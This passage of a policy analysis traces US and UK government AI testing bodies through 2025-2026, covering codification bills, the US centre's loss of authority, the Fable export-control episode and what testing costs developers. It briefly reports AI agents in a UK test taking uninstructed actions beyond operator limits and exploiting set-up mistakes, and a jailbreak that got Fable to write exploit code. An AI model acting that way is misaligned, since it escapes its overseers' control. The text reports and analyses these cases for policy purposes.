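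Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more ambitious bill, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It would authorise $100 million for the centre, move it out of NIST while keeping it in Commerce, and have it license private auditors of AI models.

The draft combines these plans with a much more controversial one, which would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Roll Call also reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also write existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Most Democrats thought the preemption clause too broad, and Transformer judged that the clause had left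 the draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress. The sponsors have since tried to pass parts of the draft separately.

Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026, and the AI Security and Innovation Act appears to have gone no further than committee. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

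### What codification would and would not protect

If Congress wrote the centre into law, a commerce secretary could no longer lawfully abolish it alone. Its duties would stay the same from one administration to the next unless Congress changed them. Recruits would have more reason to expect their jobs to still exist in two years, and members of Congress could ask why the centre was not doing something the law required.

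Codification would not guarantee funding. Obernolte's bill authorises up to $20 million, but Congress must appropriate the money separately each year and can provide less or none. Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science, by law in 1972. It stopped funding the office in 1995, and the office closed even though Congress had not repealed the law.

A determined president can also do a lot of damage to a body established by statute. Congress established the US Agency for International Development by statute in 1998, but the Trump administration ended most of its programmes in early 2025. A statute gives opponents of such cuts grounds to sue, but the staff may have found other jobs by the time a court decides.

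A government can also weaken a testing body without abolishing it, which is even harder to prevent. It can leave the director's post empty, stop hiring, stop publishing, or make decisions without consulting the body. All four have happened at the US centre, and a law requiring only that the centre exist would not have prevented them. The centre's last permanent director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director.

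Congress could write a stronger law that required the centre to publish its assessments by a deadline, leaving out dangerous details, and to report directly to Congress. The law could also give the director a fixed term. These provisions would not make a president follow the centre's advice, but they would make it more obvious when a president had ignored it. Developers could still refuse to hand over a model unless the law also gave the centre a right of access.

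### How the UK institute grew without a statute

The British institute has also had new names and a new parent, and has worked under three prime ministers from two parties: Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. Its interim director from September 2025, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ and had left the post by November 2026. The institute's staff, budget and testing all grew through these changes.

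The clearest differences between the two bodies are that successive British governments paid for the institute to grow, let it publish and wanted its advice. Jade Leung was also the prime minister's AI adviser while serving as the institute's chief technology officer, which gave it access to the prime minister while its directors changed. Other factors don't explain why the institute grew and its counterpart stayed small, since neither has a statute, both have been renamed and both kept their main agreements with developers.

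These causes are hard to separate. Steady funding let the institute hire good people, whose work gave ministers a reason to provide more money. But political support probably came first, because Sunak's government funded the team before it had any results.

A statute can still be useful, because a law matters most after government support has gone. The British institute has never faced a government that wanted to shrink it, so nobody knows how it would cope.

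### The letter to the prime minister and the calls for regulation

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks from AI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter the next day, when the prime minister was due to answer questions from senior MPs.

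The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) shows how much the government now relies on the institute. Burnham cited conversations with it as a reason for thinking that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered other countries the institute's expertise. Burnham also announced a new cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the prime minister.

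All this is good evidence that the institute has the prime minister's attention, but weaker evidence that it is independent, because the warning supported what Burnham wanted to say that day. A letter that embarrassed the government would be a better test of the institute's independence.

The institute is highly regarded, but in October Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether it was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. The MPs gave reasons for doubt in their November report. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees. The MPs listed ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of a legal right to access and of any power to halt deployment.

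Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". But turning the institute into a regulator could make developers less candid with it, and it depends on their candour. Developers may be less willing to show their weak points, and more likely to involve lawyers, if the institute can fine them rather than only advise. Parliament could reduce this problem by giving the institute a legal right to test models and leaving fines and bans to a separate regulator. Companies would still be wary, because the regulator would presumably want to see the results.

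## What happened to the US centre in 2025 and 2026

The US centre had been losing influence for months when MPs in London asked whether the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) needed more power. The US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026, kept most of its staff through the dismissals planned for February 2025. In 2026 it went through two directors in about three months. Officials also told it to stop publishing its reviews of models and, by one account, to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

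### The dismissals planned in February 2025

The institute was in a weak position even before the news of cuts. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left early that month. Its staff were not invited to the international AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The reports of 497 planned dismissals at NIST came about a week later. Axios could not tell whether the administration disliked the institute's work or had picked the people who were easiest to fire.

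Critics made two different predictions. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, expected the loss of technical staff to damage American leadership in AI. A former senior Commerce official thought the short-term effect might be small, but that the government would know less and less about what the most powerful models could do, which would become dangerous. The second prediction, which did not depend on anyone being fired, has held up better.

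The Commerce Department did start dismissing people, including some in its semiconductor programme. But sources told Axios that the cuts might spare technical staff, which would protect everyone at the institute. They also said that the institute's national security testing was continuing and that no company had withdrawn from its agreement. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that month, it named the American and British institutes as pre-deployment testers.

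By March the institute had survived, which Axios attributed to pressure from Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's expertise. Some of that pressure came from Republican senators, including Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran. But Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, backed the president. A spokesperson for Cruz and the committee's Republicans said they saw the institute as built on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe'".

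### A new name in June 2025

In late May 2025 the administration was still considering a name with "safety" in it. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release that gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at an awards ceremony that people wanted "a place to go" to ask whether a model was safe, and that the government would not regulate the answer. A week later Lutnick announced the final name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which dropped the word "safety".

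In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed this on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation as a continuation of the institute's "core mission". The group had lobbied to save the institute and had an interest in calling the result a success, but the centre's later work mostly supports that view. CAISI kept its voluntary agreements and its role as the industry's main contact in government. Over the next year it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and published research on the statistics of testing. It also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, evaluate AI before purchase.

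The change of mission had more effect on what the centre published. Lutnick had added assessing foreign rivals to its duties, and Chinese models became the main subject of its public reports.

### Burns, Fall and the notice of 5 May 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. Within days the department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration.

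Accounts of what happened differ. In a letter to Lutnick, the California Democrat Ro Khanna (2026) described Burns as "ousted just four days into his tenure". *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked Fall. A department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction, while Transformer reported that the White House had stepped in, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. It is also unclear whether Burns stayed at the centre in another role. Mitchell's article first said that he would leave, but a correction withdrew the claim.

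According to all these accounts, the government picked a researcher who had worked at two leading developers, then reversed the decision almost immediately. Fall had long experience running government science, so the centre still ended up with a qualified director.

Fall's first big announcement came on 5 May, when the department published a notice of the centre's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements covered tests before and after release as well as joint research. The notice was gone a few days later, and Gold reported that the White House had asked for its removal because it would conflict with an executive order that President Trump was about to sign.

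Deleting the notice did not cancel the agreements, and there are no reports that any of the three companies withdrew. According to Gold's sources, officials then told the centre to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings. These instructions were more serious than the deletion. Coordinating with other agencies is one of the centre's listed duties, which it could hardly do without attending their meetings.

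### The halt to publication

Trump signed the order on 2 June, setting up a classified process for assessing models' cyber abilities and giving the main roles to other agencies. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story and named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The centre was expected to keep testing models and sharing results within government.

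The directive reportedly came amid concern that criminals could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman described AI policy as "a whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies, but some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

The security argument is a reason to leave out dangerous details. A report that explains exactly how a model broke into a network could help an attacker, and UK AISI withholds some of its own findings for similar reasons. But the centre could still have published a model's overall score or the fact that it had tested the model. The argument is weaker still for the notice of 5 May, which announced agreements and gave no test results.

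One of the first objections from Congress came from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) contains his letter of 30 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. Budd supported the National Security Agency's part in testing but wanted the centre to work alongside the agency and publish what it could. His best example was the centre's research on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which had helped American businesses decide whether to use them, since a classified report would not reach most of those businesses.

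### From Fall's resignation to the White House

Fall resigned in July, about three months after taking the job. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). That may be true, but the department's April statement, quoted by Mitchell, didn't say so and called Fall the centre's "next Director". Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as the centre's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November.

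On 13 August Khanna asked Lutnick about the vacancy and about a gap in the centre's reports. According to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Lutnick had made assessing "malign foreign influence" from such models one of the centre's duties, and the centre still lists it as one.

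On 9 September Paul Christiano, the centre's best-known scientist, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation described him as still a senior technical adviser at the centre, but Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) referred to his government job in the past tense, as CNN had done in August. The foundation added that he would stay out of all OpenAI matters and "all model evaluations" at the centre. This rule sensibly protects OpenAI's competitors, but it means that even if he has stayed, the centre has lost a leading expert for its most important work.

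The centre took its third name that autumn, and Trump announced a new group. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that the group would bring together the federal government's work on AI and its dealings with industry. This gave the centre another body to work with, or to compete with for attention.

In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former officials who did not want to be named, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

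Some evidence supports the hope that working closer to Trump will bring the centre more prominence and money. Johnson wrote in July, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, that the White House had elevated the centre's work as a key way of deciding which models were a real step up in ability. Transformer thought the centre had been sidelined, but it also relayed reports that the centre would play a "crucial" part in new voluntary standards. Kratsios has told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

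Despite this, the centre still had neither a permanent director nor a bigger appropriation by early December. Being close to the president has both benefits and risks for a tester, because an official who hears about an awkward result first can act on it quickly, but can also ask for changes before anyone else sees it.

### What the centre published before and after June 2026

NIST's public list of the centre's news shows that the centre kept publishing after June, so the Associated Press went too far when it wrote that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". The table leaves out some smaller items.

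| Period | Assessments of particular models | Guidance, research and agreements |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, both American | Second draft of a set of safety guidelines |
| February 2025 to May 2026 | DeepSeek's models in 2025, then DeepSeek V4 Pro, all Chinese | Research on the statistics of testing, work on the security of agents, agreements with the General Services Administration and the nonprofit OpenMined |
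| June to November 2026 | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all Chinese | Guidance on incidents during testing, draft guide to measuring uplift |

The centre published more assessments of individual models in the months after the halt than in the sixteen months before it. It also published quickly, releasing its GLM-5.2 results nine days after finishing the work on 8 July. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with, but seemed harder to hijack than other open Chinese models. The centre and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 six days after the GLM-5.2 results.

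But all three of these models are Chinese. The government has not explained whether the halt never covered foreign models or officials made exceptions for them. American models appear in the new reports mainly for comparison. For example, UK AISI and CAISI reported that four publicly released closed models had finished the simulated attack on a company network, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. A security team would learn from this that the danger was real, but not much about the particular American model its company was about to buy.

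The latest report on NIST's list devoted to an American model covers o1 and dates from December 2024. If the list is complete, regular public reports on American models had already stopped eighteen months before the June order, but the order may have kept them from resuming. In May the centre had agreements with five American developers, and its director talked of expanding its work "in the public interest".

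A popular figure overstates the loss. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) credits the centre with "a public track record of more than forty evaluations", but NIST's list includes far fewer published model assessments. The figure makes more sense as a count of all the evaluations the centre had completed, most of which it gave only to developers and officials. If so, most of its work was already private before the order, which affected only the small but useful share that was public.

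### Work that continued

The centre's most relevant publication that autumn dealt with the kind of accident that had embarrassed developers and UK AISI in July. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The guidance covers any incident in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set, as well as near-misses.

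Some of the advice would have helped in the British incident, where UK AISI gave its agents open internet access and did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. The three agencies advise testers to state clearly what an agent may and may not do, to restrict its internet access to an approved list where possible, and to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

Five months after officials reportedly told the centre to avoid interagency meetings, it published joint guidance with two of the government's main security agencies. The restriction had evidently ended or never covered this kind of work. The centre was still producing technical work after the Associated Press described its troubles. On 24 November it then published the draft guide to measuring uplift, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

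However, good guidance does not replace published findings. It can help a developer run a better test, but the public still has to rely on the developer's account of the result. The government should also follow the last of the ten practices, which is to share information about incidents publicly.

### The missing credits in the system cards

In July, Transformer found that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities but credited the American centre with none. This is still the most striking comparison with Britain, but the evidence is too limited to conclude that political interference had stopped the centre from finding anything useful.

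UK AISI's size could explain part of the gap. Suppose it found three flaws for each of the two reports. It has about three times the centre's staff, so a centre that was equally productive per person would find one flaw per report on average. If the finds came at random, that centre would find nothing for a given report about 37 per cent of the time, and nothing for both about 14 per cent of the time. The centre could therefore have found nothing even without any interference, though chance would be a less likely explanation if UK AISI found more than three flaws per report.

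The two bodies may also have looked for different things. With GPT-5.5, for example, UK AISI attacked the safeguards while the centre measured abilities. If they divided the work the same way on the later models, UK AISI would get the credit for the vulnerabilities, because attacking safeguards produces a list of weaknesses while measuring abilities produces a score.

Secrecy is another possible explanation. By the time Anthropic released Fable in June, officials had reportedly told the centre to stop communicating with the public, and Anthropic, which was on poor terms with the White House, had little reason to name the centre. The centre could have reported flaws privately to the developers or to the NSA, which already works with it. Transformer's sources said that frontier testing was continuing as before.

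Earlier reports show that the centre could find important weaknesses. Anthropic credited both governments' testers in 2025 with helping it strengthen the filters that detect jailbreaks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 report described the centre's tests only a few months before the blanks appeared. So the centre's public contribution shrank quickly, which fits the timing of the White House's instructions. But the change happened over very few reports. Several more reports without American findings, on models the centre had clearly tested for weaknesses, would be much stronger evidence.

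### Lost posts and lost authority

The centre lost staff, but its public output did not obviously fall in 2026, and it could still assess a new Chinese model within weeks. This suggests that losing staff was not its main problem.

The signs of lost authority are clearer. The White House overruled the centre on a routine announcement, and officials limited what it could publish and where it could speak. It also had little influence on the summer's biggest decisions, about Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. A larger staff could have produced better findings, but it would not have fixed any of this because the same officials could still have ignored those findings.

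The administration's defenders could fairly reply that elected leaders are entitled to decide who advises them, and that a testing body has no right to the last word. But the government had a practical reason to listen, because few other officials could judge whether a developer's technical claims were true. When the findings stay private, outsiders can't check whether the government ignored good advice or received poor advice.

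A president could restore the centre's authority within weeks by appointing a director and letting the centre publish again, whereas UK AISI took most of a year to build a team of the centre's size. But the centre has to keep its testers until that happens, and ignoring their work makes them harder to keep.

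## Whether cutting the tester would help companies compete

When reports of the planned dismissals at NIST came out in February 2025, Alexandra Reeve Givens made a claim about both business and safety. Givens runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group. In a statement that Meyer quoted, Givens said that closing the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI from June 2025, CAISSI since autumn 2026) "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive". It would also, Givens said, undermine efforts to make AI tools safe and effective. The part about business seems to rest on an argument like this:

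1. Companies can refuse the institute's tests and ignore its findings, so closing it would free them from no obligation.
2. The institute coordinates work that the whole industry needs.
3. Closing it would therefore cost companies something and gain them nothing.

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, added that the savings would be "trivial" and the harm to national security "immense". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called cost-cutting at NIST "a gift to China". All three led groups that campaign on technology policy, and their statements included no figures. But readers can check much of what they said, partly because in 2026 the government restricted two companies' models while giving little attention to its own tester.

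### The case for less government testing

Vice President JD Vance and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued against regulation in general. Vance told the Paris summit that American AI would remain "the gold standard worldwide" and called for fewer rules. Lutnick complained in 2025 about "censorship and regulations". On this view, American companies lead because their government does not slow them down, and a body founded to address safety is likely to delay them.

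Frazier considered how supporters of the layoffs might apply this to NIST by arguing that removing cautious staff would speed up progress. Frazier replied that NIST carries out policies that other people set. That is fair for NIST as a whole, but less so for the institute, which had some freedom to choose which dangers to test for.

A stronger case came in 2026 from people who worried about what voluntary tests might turn into. In May, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI testing about three hours before the ceremony. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had phoned that morning to warn that voluntary review could harden into licensing and hand China the lead. The full argument has more steps than Givens's:

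1. Developers need the government's goodwill, so they cannot safely refuse a "voluntary" test.
2. Once all the leading developers take part, officials can hold up a release until they are satisfied.
3. Delay is expensive when a model is out of date within months, and large companies can bear it more easily than small ones.
4. Officials who can delay a model can also ask for other things, such as changes to what it says about politics.
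5. Companies would therefore compete better with less government testing.

Several writers have defended parts of this argument. Kristian Stout, quoted in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), said that a review built on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later" and become a bottleneck that only the richest companies could get through. Stout also feared pressure over lawful content. The James Madison Institute imagined officials asking a developer to explain why its model disagreed with federal policy. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026) compares pre-approval to requiring government permission to publish, which the United States has long rejected. Castro added that foreign developers would carry on regardless.

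There is also a safety argument against delay. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted by Encode, said that many of the worst risks come from how companies use models internally. Barriers to release would not reduce those risks, and would lengthen the time before outside experts can examine a model.

Yet several of these critics want to keep the American centre. Castro asks Congress to give it more money. The James Madison Institute and *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) both recommend its voluntary tests as the alternative to compulsion. They oppose letting the government withhold permission. Their argument would support cuts only if someone showed that a government with a tester will always end up using it as a gatekeeper.

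### The restrictions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June 2026 inviting developers to give agencies up to 30 days with their most capable models before release, down from 90 in the leaked draft. The order also ruled out any mandatory licence.

A week later Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had helped attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

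Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what followed. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 that afternoon, the company received an export-control order signed by Lutnick. The order required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

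Lawyers had not seen an order like this before. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The two sides still disagree about how serious the flaw was. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models the company tried on the exploit, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had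 shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research, and CyberScoop found other experts who agreed.

The administration blamed Anthropic's attitude as much as the flaw for the export controls. One official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another official, quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, called the controls "a last resort" after hours of begging.

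On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day after a 19-day absence. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks more of users' harmless coding requests, a drawback that continued after the ban ended.

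OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience. Two White House offices asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. About 20 partners would get access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was approving it "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI accepted the limit as a short-term step but objected to making such limits the default, because they kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. The limited preview began on 26 June, and the public launch followed 13 days later, on 9 July.

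A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had needed no permission and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". Few outsiders accepted this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* and the Center for American Progress described the result as a de facto licensing regime. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, did the same in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), and complained that even the administration didn't know what a developer had to do to qualify. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, thought the arrangement might be worse than formal licensing, which at least requires published reasons and allows appeals.

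Sacks and Stout were therefore right that a voluntary system can become mandatory, and this one did so in less than two weeks. But the episode is little reason to cut the tester. Lutnick used export law, which a different part of the Commerce Department administers, and he could have signed the same letter even if the centre had never existed.

### Whether a stronger tester would have prevented it

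The argument over Fable depended on whether Amazon's technique unlocked anything that weaker models could not already do. An evaluation body with its software ready could have run the same prompts on several models and had at least a rough answer within a day. It would also have been a better judge than either company. Amazon sells access to AI models and invests in Anthropic, so its motives were unclear, and Anthropic was defending its own product.

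There was also no agreed scale for how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easy it is to find

A public tester could have written a scale like this in advance, which would have given officials a reason to treat a narrow flaw differently from a universal one. Anthropic's proposal is still useful, but when companies draft the scale used to judge their own products, someone else needs to check it.

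However, the centre was involved in June. It had apparently already tested the model, and Transformer reported that its director, Chris Fall, had been briefed on what the model could do. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had the influence. Amazon took its concerns to Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. With 100 more testers, the centre would have had better evidence, but the officials with influence were not asking for it.

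Evidence may not have mattered most, either. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* relayed a *Washington Post* report that the conflict had begun before Fable's release, when Anthropic gave 150 more organisations access to an earlier Mythos model. If officials had already decided to act, a finding that the jailbreak was minor would probably have changed the timing or the stated reason more than the outcome.

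The centre was more useful in ending the restrictions. It tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the public launch followed. It also tested Fable's old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the centre's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's specialists thought well of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had led to the ban. Anthropic's account is the only public one, because officials had told the centre that same month to stop publishing its reviews.

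A bigger team could probably have shortened both episodes, especially the wait for GPT-5.6, which was partly due to testing. But preventing the Fable order would have required officials to consult the tester before restricting a model, by rule or at least by habit.

### What a test costs a developer

A voluntary test takes up some of a developer's staff time, because engineers have to set up access, answer questions and fix what the testers find. If ten people spend three working weeks on this and each costs the company $4,000 a day, the total is $600,000. A company that can afford to train a frontier model will hardly notice. A start-up with 60 employees would notice losing a sixth of them for three weeks, but very few companies that size train models the centre would ask to test.

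Anthropic's latest offers go further, promising staff to work beside government evaluators, teams for joint research and "a significant compute allocation". These could cost many times more than a single test. But Anthropic had just lost its main product for 19 days when it made them, so they are better evidence of what a company will spend for the government's goodwill than of what testing costs.

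Delaying a launch could cost a company much more than the staff time spent on government testing, but the length of any delay depends on when the testing happens. Developers spend weeks testing a model themselves before release, and if the government tests it during those weeks, the launch need not move. This seems to have happened with Fable. The outside testing took place in the weeks before launch, and Anthropic kept to a release date it had given the government in advance.

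Testing can hold companies back when their models have to wait in a queue. Frazier and Rozenshtein support early access but accept that a 90-day window is a real disadvantage when companies are competing to release quickly. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who counted six model releases in three months. With a 90-day window, a tester could have had all six models to test at once. With a 30-day window and evenly spaced releases, it would usually have had two. The centre is so small that a backlog is a reasonable fear, and cutting staff would make any backlog worse for as long as the White House still wanted the tests.

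Testing also puts secrets at risk, because the testers may hold an unreleased model. A leak could harm a developer much more than a few days' delay would. That risk is a reason to spend more on the tester's security or to have fewer testers, but it is hardly a reason to cut a tester's funding.

Closing the centre would save the government about $15 million a year, which is "trivial", to use Green-Lowe's word, beside the sums involved in the AI industry. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at roughly $1 trillion, about 67,000 times as much. A company's value isn't directly comparable with a yearly budget, but OpenAI and its partners also planned to invest up to $500 billion in data centres through Stargate, and $15 million is 0.003 per cent of that. The companies wouldn't receive the savings either. Even if the government divided the money equally among the five developers that have agreements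 with the centre, each would get $3 million a year.

### Why developers support the centre

Most of the evidence suggests that companies do not consider the tests a serious burden, since they would presumably ask Congress to end the tests if they did. *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) reports that in July 2024 more than 45 companies, universities and campaign groups signed a letter asking Congress to write the institute into law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed a second letter that October, organised by ITI, a trade association for technology companies, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024). Smaller AI companies such as Cohere and Clarifai also signed, which is evidence against the theory that testing mainly helps the largest companies.

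Industry support for the centre survived the change of president. By August 2026, Gold found that much of the industry saw the centre as its natural point of contact with government. OpenAI went furthest, asking Congress in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed the order, to make the centre permanent and have its director report to a cabinet member. It also called for faster hiring, competitive pay and classified computing at the centre. Once the centre was ready, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before release. Six weeks later, after the GPT-5.6 delay, Lehane repeated the request for a stronger centre on OpenAI's behalf in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) and stressed the need for a "consistent and repeatable approach".

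Companies have their own reasons for wanting a federal tester. Under OpenAI's plan, the centre could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it ran out of time, the developer could launch without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks. A company that accepted the plan would therefore face one federal tester with no power to punish it, instead of several state regulators with that power.

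Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, found two more problems. The centre would develop some of its most important methods with the companies it was going to evaluate. The testing requirement would also apply only as far as the centre had the capacity to test. If three models arrived together and the team could finish only two before the deadline, the third could legally go on sale untested. A developer could therefore publicly support compulsory testing and still benefit if Congress never funded it.

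OpenAI asked for the centre to be funded, which counts in its favour. A better test of its sincerity would be whether it lobbied as hard for a bill that funded the centre without overriding state laws.

Khan also thought that compulsory tests and audits could impose costs that hold back start-ups trying to reach the frontier. That would depend on where Congress set the threshold and who paid, and OpenAI's plan left both open.

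Even in its statement protesting against the Fable order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts". This power would also bind Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic may expect to pass the tests more easily than they would. Still, a company that only wanted a friendly tester would not normally ask for one that could block its own products.

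The industry's support therefore shows that developers think the benefits of voluntary tests outweigh the drawbacks, but it is poor evidence that the tests are strict enough.

### Buyers, foreign standards and Chinese models

Supporters of the centre say that it helps American companies sell their products. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that large companies and operators of critical infrastructure may hesitate to use the newest models without knowing how risky they are. This is plausible, since a hospital or bank has no good way to check a model's cyber abilities on its own. But Frazier and Rozenshtein don't measure how many buyers have held back, and the centre is unlikely to reassure many of them while it publishes no reviews of American models.

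The Fable ban probably affected buyers' trust more than any test result did. Companies around the world lost a product overnight because of a decision in Washington that they could not foresee or appeal. Londoño, who opposes formal vetting, made a similar point about the harm to businesses that rely on these models.

Another hoped-for gain is influence over foreign rules. At his confirmation hearing in early 2025, Lutnick praised NIST's light-touch cybersecurity standards and said he wanted the same for AI: "Set those standards so the world heeds our standards". The US Department of Commerce later told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and to ensure American dominance of international standards. If regulators in Brussels and Tokyo also accepted tests done in Washington, developers would avoid a good deal of repeated work.

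Lutnick wants the world to copy American methods, but that has not happened yet. The EU has its own legal power to evaluate American models, and other evaluators have adopted a British toolkit. The government needs people to develop and explain its methods if others are to copy them, so Lutnick's own goal is an argument against cuts. Foreign officials will also be less willing to adopt a standard if its sponsor describes it as a means of dominance.

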